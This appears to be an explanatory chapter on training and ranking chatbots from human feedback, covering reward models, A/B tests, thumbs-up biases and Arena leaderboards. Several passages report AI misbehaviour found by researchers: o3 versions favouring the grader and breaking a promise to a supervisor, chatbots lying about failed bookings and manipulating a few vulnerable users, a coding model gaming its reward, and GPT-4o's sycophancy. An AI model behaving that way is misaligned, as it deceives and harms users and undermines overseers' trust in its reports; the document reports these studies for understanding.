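To find the most useful pairs to show people, the researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and chose the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

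### Disagreement inside a reward model

A reward model also has to combine people's answers. The loss formula does this automatically, treating disagreement as random error around a single scale. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for training agents on preferences, warns that this can lead to poor conclusions about what people want when their errors or biases follow a pattern.

If the five raters compare only the mask and the landscape, the mask wins by three votes to two, and the Bradley–Terry model puts it ahead by log(3/2), or 0.41 points. An agent trained only to maximise this reward would make masks every time. Under Lehman and Miikkulainen's rule, the landscape would still become a parent about two-fifths of the time.

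Now suppose the same people also compare the landscape and the mask with the stripes. The landscape wins seven of its ten comparisons and the mask wins six. Fitting the formula to all the answers at once puts the landscape about 0.3 points ahead. The winner changes because the developer showed people more pairs, even though nobody changed their mind. Reporting only the final scores hides this, so anyone judging such a system should ask which pairs people saw and how often they disagreed.

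### What people still judge in 2026

Developers train chatbots in much the same way, using written replies instead of clips, and call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert considers human preference data hard to replace.

Developers now use two other sources of scores alongside human comparisons. When an answer can be checked automatically, for example by running a program's tests, they can use the result as the reward. They can also use an AI judge, a model that rates or compares outputs in place of a person. Human comparisons are most useful where there is no right answer to check. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, gives three examples: which poem is better, which explanation is clearer and which tone is kinder.

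AI judges can imitate people's choices in matters of taste, but they may not reproduce the variety of a human crowd. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder in which an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the volunteers' place. The model chose parents for 20 generations at a time, published images and rated them. In the standard set-up, it kept returning to the same few images and filled the collection with near-copies. The volunteers' collection scored higher on all four of the researchers' measures, though the lead was sometimes small. On visual variety, the volunteers' collection scored 0.681 and the model's scored 0.614.

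The researchers then gave the AI model 1,000 personalities to choose from, such as one that was always looking for the dry red of terracotta. This raised the variety of subjects in the pictures to 0.734, slightly above the volunteers' 0.730. But between 10 and 20 per cent of the images in collections with many personalities were now noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. The measure of variety used captions from an AI model, which may have described the same kind of noise in many different ways. Earle and colleagues suggest asking people to judge the images to calibrate such measures. People's comparisons can therefore also show whether an AI judge or an automatic measure is reliable.

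### Learning to please the grader

Scoring by computer avoids tired judges, but the model in training may learn to aim for whatever earns a high score instead of what its developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at four stages of a training run that included no safety training.

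Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because a model that follows the grader, the automatic process that scores its work, behaves just like one that follows the developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy then used more single quotation marks than the second, the model was following the grader.

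Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 favored the grader more than earlier versions did, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed much less over training when the documents put two of these other parties in conflict. This suggests that the models had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at learning from the documents.

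The researchers found the same pattern in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. In the late version of o3, the first copy broke its promise 87 per cent of the time and the second 9 per cent, compared with 40 and 24 per cent in the early version. The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader than the early version's did. A second test, in which the model came under pressure to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

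All of this comes from a single training run, and the increase was clearer in some coding tests than in others. To check the method, the researchers had trained other models to favour the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model favoured, but had trouble with the one trained to favour users.

These experiments used an automatic grader, so they do not show how a model responds to scores based on human judgement. However, Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a kind of grader, and a model could learn to seek high scores from one in the same way. Users' feedback can produce a similar fault, sycophancy, in which a model tells people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or useful. More varied training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards will also score well on the new tasks.

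## Learning from the users of a live product

People in the middle of a game or a conversation rarely want to stop to give ratings or comparisons, so some developers infer their judgement from their behaviour. *Automatic Content Generation in the Galactic Arms Race Video Game* (Hastings, Guha and Stanley, 2009) describes a space-combat game that evolved new weapons from the ones players fired most.

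Each player flew a ship with room for three guns. A small neural network, of the same type as those behind Picbreeder's images, controlled the path and colour of each gun's particles. All the evolved guns were equally strong and differed only in the pattern they fired. While a player fired one gun, its fitness rose at a constant rate and the fitness of the other two fell at the same rate. The researchers kept fitness between 1 and 1,000, so that people who played all day could not dominate. When a player destroyed an enemy base, the game created a new gun in one of three ways:

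- 80 per cent of the time, it mutated a gun that some player was carrying, choosing guns with higher fitness more often.
- 10 per cent of the time, it used a gun that the developers had bred in advance.
- 10 per cent of the time, it made a random gun.

A preview showed the new gun's firing pattern, and the gun could have offspring only if a player picked it up. Players therefore judged each gun twice, without having to know it. Over about two months, the public server had 1,007 accounts and produced 379,081 guns, and players picked up 35 per cent of them.

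Players clearly preferred the evolved guns to the basic ones they started with, which fired in a straight line and accounted for only 1.5 per cent of kills. This does not show that selection by use produced the improvement, because random guns with interesting patterns might also have beaten the basic ones, a comparison Hastings and colleagues left for future work. Firing a gun is also an ambiguous sign of preference, since a player may fire it because it is beautiful, because it wins or because the other two are worse.

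### One turn of the cycle

Chatbot companies also learn from use, but often with paid annotators between the users and the training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, give a detailed account of how Meta did this for a service on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people create AI characters and chat with them. Starting from the company's Llama 3.1 model, the team built 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. After the launch, each version went through roughly these steps:

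1. **Release and log.** The current version chats with users, and the company logs the conversations. Staff and contractors also chat with it through an internal tool.
2. **Filter.** Programs remove unsafe conversations and those that could identify someone.
3. **Sample.** Another program discards near-duplicates and balances what is left. At least 10 per cent of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no character may supply more than 3 per cent, however popular it is.
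4. **Compare.** Annotators read the character's description and the conversation so far, then choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.
5. **Train reward models.** The main reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices, with the loss that Christiano and colleagues used. Smaller models learn to predict what users do, such as pressing thumbs-up or continuing the chat within ten minutes.
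6. **Train the next version.** Existing models write several replies to each logged conversation. The new version learns to imitate the highest-scoring reply if it passes a set threshold. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the version to earn more reward.
7. **Test.** The team checks the new version on stored conversations, then gives it to a random share of users.

The main reward therefore came from annotators. Users supplied the conversations at the start and the test result at the end.

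The team had to keep repeating the cycle because its reward models quickly went out of date. A model trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 correctly predicted 72.5 per cent of that month's choices but only 56 to 58 per cent of those in the next three batches, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When annotators chatted with the characters instead of reading stored conversations, the model's accuracy on later batches was no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data largely restored accuracy.

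The team also trained two copies of the same model, one on conversations with the latest version and one on conversations with older versions. In a test on users, the copy trained on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user than the other.

Training on a product's own conversations can also reinforce the chatbot's habits. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so it could not reward them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. In response, the team cleaned up the conversations as well as the reward model.

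### What the A/B tests measured

In an A/B test, a developer randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions. Meta typically gave the new version to 10 per cent of traffic, kept another 10 per cent on the current version, and measured both groups for seven days.

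The team reported two measures of engagement. Engagement breadth is the share of days on which a user took part, averaged over everyone in the group. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among users who were active at all.

Depth can mislead on its own. Suppose that 50 people in the comparison group send 1,000 messages, or 20 each. With the new version, ten people who would have sent two messages each are put off and send none, leaving 40 people who send 980 messages, or 24.5 each. Depth has risen by 22.5 per cent although nobody sent an extra message. Breadth would fall, so evaluators need to read the two numbers together.

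These are the results for the eight public versions. The last two columns show how often the reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's, first on user conversations and then on internal ones.

| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, user conversations (%) | Win rate, internal conversations (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | −0.38* | +3.5* | 52.2 | 49.7 |
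| 9 | +1.73 | +1.4* | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| 10 | +2.09 | +3.8 | 63.7 | 65.8 |
| 11 | +4.47 | +18.2 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| 12 | +0.05* | −2.9 | 70.7 | 43.7 |
| 13 | +2.12 | +19.4 | 58.8 | 57.3 |
| 14 | +8.8 | +11.2 | 68.1 | 57.3 |
| 15 | +0.41* | +5.0 | 55.7 | 50.3 |

\* The margin of error includes zero, so the change may be due to chance.

The results are good for a quality that has no formula, but Nie and colleagues slightly overstate them by counting seven of the eight versions as gains on both measures. Seven versions rose on each measure, but only six rose on both. Four of those six rose by more than the margin of error on both measures.

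It is less clear how much of the gain came from better conversation. An A/B test measures the combined effect of everything that differs between two versions, and version 9 introduced pictures. A separate test found that pictures raised breadth by 1.7 per cent over a text-only version, about as much as the whole release gained. A seven-day test also cannot show whether people keep using a new feature after the novelty wears off.

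### How version 12 failed

Version 12, released in November 2024, looked like the best version yet on users' conversations. The reward model scored its replies above version 11's 70.7 per cent of the time. Earlier successful versions had mostly had win rates between 50 and 65 per cent. On internal conversations, however, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. When real users tried version 12, breadth stayed flat and depth fell by 2.9 per cent.

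Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. A reward model is most reliable for replies similar to those that annotators have compared, but reinforcement learning favours any reply that scores highly, including unfamiliar ones that the reward model overrates. Version 12 had improved its reward scores on one set of conversations without becoming more engaging.

The team then decided to keep win rates below 65 per cent and ideally around 60. It also treated a large gap between user and internal conversations as a warning. A version that scores too well may be held back because a sudden jump can mean that the reward model is wrong.

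There is little evidence for the exact threshold. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 slightly exceeded it, with a win rate of 68.1 per cent on user conversations, and produced the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also slightly over the threshold and did very well. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12, the one that failed, much more clearly. That gap was 27 percentage points for version 12 and 11 for version 14, the next largest. But one failure is not enough to determine where a warning level should be.

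### What a thumbs-up records

Since users' behaviour was the final test, Meta could have trained on it directly and skipped the annotators. In a small study, models that predicted thumbs-up and continuation did largely agree with the main reward model about which versions were better. But the team found several biases that a chatbot could exploit if it trained on these predictions:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and press thumbs-up on the final answer. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favours a long answer even when a question would be more useful.
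- People tend to press it at the end of a conversation, among the thanks and good wishes, so flattery and goodbyes score well.
- The balance of positive and negative signals differs between, say, romantic role-play and picture requests. A reward model can predict the signal by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the reply.
- A user who was already pleased or annoyed may react to the earlier conversation more than to the latest reply.

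The last two problems can affect continuation as well as thumbs-up. Meta therefore used both predictions only as extra scores when choosing replies for the new version to imitate, and left them out of reinforcement learning, where the chatbot would have had far more opportunity to exploit their faults.

Another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did use a signal of this kind in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*: the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot could attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand received one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained to earn them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in how often users gave hearts.

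They then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight this reward had beside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts (%) | Change in helpfulness score (%) | Replies containing "bye" (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | +9.7 | −4 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | +28 | −16 | 2.8 |

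In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The chatbot learned to say it more often, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies.

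The hearts experiment failed for a different reason than version 12. Meta's reward model had wrongly predicted that version 12 would be more engaging. It correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but hearts had become a worse guide to quality. The fall in helpfulness calls for some caution because the score came from a model of annotators' judgements, and Han and colleagues doubt that annotators always share users' priorities.

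### Who presses the button

Most users never press a feedback button, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people read a reply and 600 of them like it. If 5 per cent of those 600 press thumbs-up and 1 per cent of the other 400 press thumbs-down, the developer sees 30 positive ratings and 4 negative ones. The ratings are 88 per cent positive, although only 60 per cent of readers liked the reply.

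The bias can also reverse a ranking, because it doesn't raise every reply's score equally. Suppose only half of 1,000 readers like a second reply, but they like it more strongly, and 10 per cent of them press thumbs-up. If 1 per cent of the rest press thumbs-down, the developer sees 50 positive presses and 5 negative ones, which gives the less popular reply 91 per cent approval.

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for signals that are only ever positive, such as copying a reply. A user who does not copy a reply may dislike it, or may like it but have no reason to copy it. The paper sorts users into four groups by whether they like the reply and whether they are inclined to act on their opinion. Only those who like it and are inclined to act will copy it, so the other three groups look the same in the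 logs.

The method estimates two probabilities for each reply: $p$, that a user likes it, and $t$, that a user is inclined to act. A share $pt$ of users will copy the reply. Among those who do not, the proportion who liked it anyway is

$$\frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If 60 per cent of people like a remark in casual conversation but only 5 per cent are inclined to copy such remarks, the formula gives a probability of 0.57/0.97, or about 59 per cent, that someone who didn't copy it liked it. A missing copy is therefore almost no evidence of dislike. If 60 per cent also like an answer to a factual question, but 90 per cent are inclined to copy good answers of that kind, the probability falls to 0.06/0.46, or about 13 per cent, so a missing copy is strong evidence of dislike. The reward model trains on these proportions instead of counting every uncopied reply as a failure. The method then updates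 both estimates and repeats the calculation.

To test the new method, the researchers took three collections of replies with known ratings and simulated which users would respond. When they counted all missing responses as dislikes, the reward model predicted 12, 15 and 55 per cent of the variation in the true ratings. The new method raised this to 31, 52 and 79 per cent, compared with 28, 48 and 75 per cent for the best of the older corrections. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting for missing responses at all, whichever method was used.

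This is promising, but live feedback would be harder. A copy rate of 3 per cent would result if 60 per cent of people liked the reply and 5 per cent of them were inclined to act, but also if 6 per cent liked it and half of them were inclined to act. Wang and colleagues prove that their method removes the bias if it estimates the four groups correctly, but the copy rate alone is not enough to tell whether it has. The method also uses no information about the person, only the prompt and the reply, so it cannot correct for some kinds of users responding more than others. It assumes that everyone who copies a reply likes it.

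### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that had done well with test users. The company released the version, an update to the GPT-4o model, over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

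The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

OpenAI believed user feedback was part of the cause. It had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down presses, along with changes to the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the new reward had probably made the problem worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the new reward from that of the other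 changes.

The results of OpenAI's automatic tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

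An A/B test is poor protection against sycophancy because it may rely on the same users' judgments as the training did. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably favor it again in the test. The expert testers used a different standard, so their doubts added information that a larger A/B test might not have supplied.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

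### Models that manipulate a few users

OpenAI's update changed the model for everyone, so the problem was obvious within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a fault that would be harder to notice. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics.

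In the booking conversations, the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the chatbot told them about the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the conversations about personal problems, some users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence and rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot learned to encourage them, although it had started with safety training and behaved well at first.

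The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the personal-problem conversations reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and manipulate them, while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice. It learned this without being instructed to single anyone out, because treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall.

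An average can hide this kind of harm or even make it look like an improvement. If manipulation raises approval from 50 to 90 per cent among 2 per cent of users, overall approval rises by 0.8 percentage points, and the manipulative version would look slightly better in an A/B test that reported only the average.

Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and both worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Having an AI judge remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot began discouraging people from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that manipulated 2 per cent of its users. The researchers suggest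 inspecting conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

No real person took part, so the experiments do not show how often this happens in practice. The vulnerable users were fairly easy to spot because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or over-dependent. However, the researchers report that the effect did not depend on this wording. Testing this on real users would mean deliberately exposing vulnerable people to manipulation. The study is best taken as a warning about what training on approval can produce if even a few users reward harmful replies.

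### The case for live feedback

Despite these failures, developers have good reasons to learn from users. Annotators judge conversations they have no stake in, using someone else's guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' choices may reflect the developer's priorities more than those of the people using the product. For example, an annotator can pick the better-looking of two travel plans, but without the traveller's knowledge of what the trip is for.

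Live feedback works best in programming tools, because their users leave clearer evidence of whether they got what they wanted. The code editor Cursor suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes training on these choices in a system that handles over 400 million requests a day, more than any company could pay annotators to judge.

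Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, but that the person directing the work is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real users' responses avoids this problem. Cursor could release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

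Composer also learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid commands as failures and the second by changing the reward.

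Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier with live training but also harder to hide, because real users have work to finish and soon notice when a tool isn't helping. This is plausible for programming, but the company discovered the unnecessary questions by monitoring how often the model made edits, so it still had to track something besides the reward. In a conversation about someone's feelings, there may be no equivalent of a failed program from which the user or developer could tell that something is wrong.

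### Engagement and benefit

Engagement is how much people use a product, and benefit is how much better off it leaves them. The two often rise together because people tend to return to things that help them, but a feature can also increase engagement by keeping someone chatting later into the night than they wanted.

Meta's goal for its AI characters was engagement, which is what its A/B tests measured. Some of the improvements probably also benefited users. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 to 5.8 per cent, as scored by an AI judge, so people more often got the character they had asked for. But Nie and colleagues report no measure of whether people felt better, slept less or saw their friends more often. The 19.4 per cent gain in engagement depth for version 13 could have come from lonely people who found comfort as well as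 people who wished they had stopped sooner.

Different behavioural signals can reward opposite behaviour. A chatbot trained on hearts learned to end conversations early, while training on continuation would reward it for prolonging them. Neither signal depends on whether the person had finished what they came to do.

Waiting longer before measuring helps with some of this. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an immediate thumbs-up because bad advice may please someone today and cost them money next month. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. That may only be because people who already liked the chatbot both gave hearts and came back. Continued use is also weak evidence of benefit where a product can make people dependent on it.

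A developer can use an A/B test to measure outcomes other than engagement, for example by asking users in each group a month later whether the advice worked or whether they regret the time they spent. These answers are slower and more expensive to collect than clicks, and some people won't reply.

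## Testing and ranking systems by human votes and human play

Only the owner of a product can run an A/B test on its users, and the test usually compares two versions of the same product. Comparing chatbots from different companies, or programs with people, requires other test designs. The main ones are blind votes between two systems, games between a system and people, and believability tests, in which players try to tell whether an opponent is human.

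### Blind votes on Arena

The best-known voting site for chatbots opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, run by the research organisation LMSYS. It later became a company called LMArena and is now just Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how a vote works:

1. A visitor types any question or request.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names.
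3. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, for a tie or for "both are bad".
4. The site reveals the names.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the models' names appear do not count towards the ranking. Visitors therefore can't favour a company they like, unless they recognise its model from the answer.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge a sample of the same answers, spending three to five minutes on each pair and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the visitors 73 to 83 per cent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. The researchers attributed most of the difference to visitors making mistakes or missing factual errors. An Arena vote is therefore a fair guide to which answer people like, but a weaker guide to which is correct.

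The result also depends on what visitors ask. In a small test with an AI judge, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 on 97 per cent of requests to program a game but only 53 per cent of requests for film recommendations. A site whose visitors mostly wanted films would have shown the two models as nearly equal. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, so the mix of questions may differ from what people would ask at a bank or a school.

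### From votes to scores

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use to predict people's choices. On the scale that most rankings use, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A computer searches for the set of scores that makes the actual votes most probable.

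Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. The odds are 1.5 to 1 and 2.33 to 1, which puts A about 70 points above B and B about 147 points above C. Adding points multiplies the odds, so the formula predicts that A would beat C with odds of 3.5 to 1, or 78 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared them. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

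The shortcut fails when preferences do not fit on a single scale. If people then compared A with C and A won only 60 per cent of the votes, no three scores could match all the results. The computed scores would be a compromise that depended on how many votes each pair had received. Arena therefore gives less weight to votes on pairs that appear often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) notes that an improved version of this weighting, introduced in July 2025, made the scores less certain and produced more ties.

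The method is known to work less well when models receive uneven numbers of votes. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when each model had a similar number of comparisons, and that Glicko, a ranking system used in competitive video games, was more consistent. Weighting corrects for pairs that appear too often but can't make up for missing votes.

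### Reading an interval and a tie

Each score comes with a 95 per cent interval. In an example from LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a model scores 1,124, with an interval from 1,118 to 1,131. If Arena repeatedly collected new votes from the same kind of visitors, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. The interval accounts only for chance in which votes came in, so it would be just as narrow if all the voters were programmers.

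Arena also gives each model a rank spread, from the best to the worst rank it could plausibly have. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of the model's own. In this invented example, every score has a margin of 5 points:

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread |
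|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 1,527 | 1,522–1,532 | 1–2 |
| B | 1,520 | 1,515–1,525 | 1–3 |
| C | 1,512 | 1,507–1,517 | 2–3 |

Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. This rule treats A and C as tied because either could be second, even though A's interval lies entirely above C's. Comparing the intervals is safer.

Overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal either. If the errors in A's and B's scores are independent, the margin on the difference between the scores is $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2}$, or about 7.1 points. Their 7-point gap is just below that margin. An 8-point gap would exceed it, even though the two intervals would still overlap.

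### How many votes a ranking needs

The smaller the gap between two models, the more votes it takes to detect. If $p$ is the stronger model's expected share of the votes, the 95 per cent margin shrinks to the size of its lead after about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

direct votes, leaving out ties:

| Gap in points | Expected win rate (%) | Direct votes needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
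| 1 | 50.1 | 460,000 |
| 7 | 51.0 | 9,500 |
| 26 | 53.7 | 700 |
| 100 | 64.0 | 50 |

These are minimum figures. With 9,500 votes, a true gap of 7 points would show up clearly only about half the time, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 19,000 votes.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon. The tenth model had 1,501 points, 26 fewer than the first.

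Most of the evidence for comparing any two models is indirect and comes from votes on each model against opponents they share. If those opponents are about equally strong and their scores are well established, it takes roughly 19,000 votes for each of the two models to bring the margin of error on the gap between them down to 7 points. The average model on the leaderboard has about 43,000 votes, but new models have far fewer, and Arena can list a model after 1,000. At that point its margin of error is about 22 points, enough to cover most of the top ten.

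Even a well-established lead of 7 points would matter little to most users, because they would prefer the leader's answer only 51 times in 100. The median cost per task was 5 cents for Carbon and 3 cents for Argon, which might matter more to a company with many users. On software questions, Carbon led Argon by only one point, 1,549 to 1,548 (Arena, 2026). That category had about 3.1 million votes in total, but separating the two models would take about 460,000 direct votes between them.

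### Length, bold type and other matters of style

More votes do not improve a ranking if people are voting for something other than what its readers want to know. A long answer with headings and bold type may win because it is better or because it looks more thorough. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, tries to separate these two effects by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula, as if length were an extra competitor with its own score.

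For each pair of answers, the researchers divided the difference in length by the combined length. A difference of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. They did the same for headings, lists and bold type. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to winning, so that the models' scores reflected only what these features did not account for. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

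Arena now uses this correction, called style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* tests an extension that also corrects for the number of emojis and how positive the answer sounds.

The French government site Compar:IA runs similar votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of them and found that bold type and a varied vocabulary were most consistently linked with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11 per cent better odds of winning, after allowing for the model and the other features. In an otherwise even match, that corresponds to a win rate of 52.6 per cent, or a lead of about 18 rating points, more than twice Carbon's lead on Arena. Correcting for everything they measured moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

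It is unclear whether the corrected ranking is better. A longer answer may be a better one, for example because it shows its working, and the correction then removes credit that the model earned. Li and colleagues acknowledged this and hoped to run randomised trials. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with independent tests of ability and found no sign that the corrected one was more accurate, so they recommend publishing the two side by side.

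In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller vote on ten models, the longer answer won 72 per cent of 999 decisive votes. Style control narrowed the gap between the top and bottom models from 365 to 208 points, but models with longer answers still tended to score higher. The correction may have been too weak, or the better models may have written longer answers.

Changes to the site can bring in new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into blind votes. In these votes, people favoured answers shown on the left and answers from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias, as it had for style.

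### Choosing the best of many private tests

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants leading up to the release of Llama 4. Companies could see the results and publish only the best, so the published score could partly reflect luck.

To show the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Singh and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper makes clear.

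LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the 17-point difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company would still gain by picking the higher of two noisy scores. The larger model's two versions differed by 38 points, slightly more than chance would easily explain, so one was probably better at winning votes.

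The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in a simulation in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replied that these figures depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

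A rough calculation supports the smaller figure for variants that are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their scores would typically be off by about 6 points, and the highest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high on average. With 1,000 votes each, the highest of 27 scores would be about 22 points too high. Both errors are far below 100 points but larger than the current gap between first and second place.

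LMArena also argued that the error disappears as new votes come in, which is true, but it happens gradually. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and receives 2,000 more after release, the old votes are still three-fifths of the total, and an 11-point error shrinks only to about 7 points.

If the variants really differ, the gain doesn't fade, because the company has found the one that visitors like best. LMArena considers this a good use of the site, but Singh and colleagues worry that companies are fitting their models to Arena's visitors instead of improving them generally. They trained a small model on different mixtures of data and found that increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions,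 with answers judged by an AI. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of question, but not how many points it would gain from human voters.

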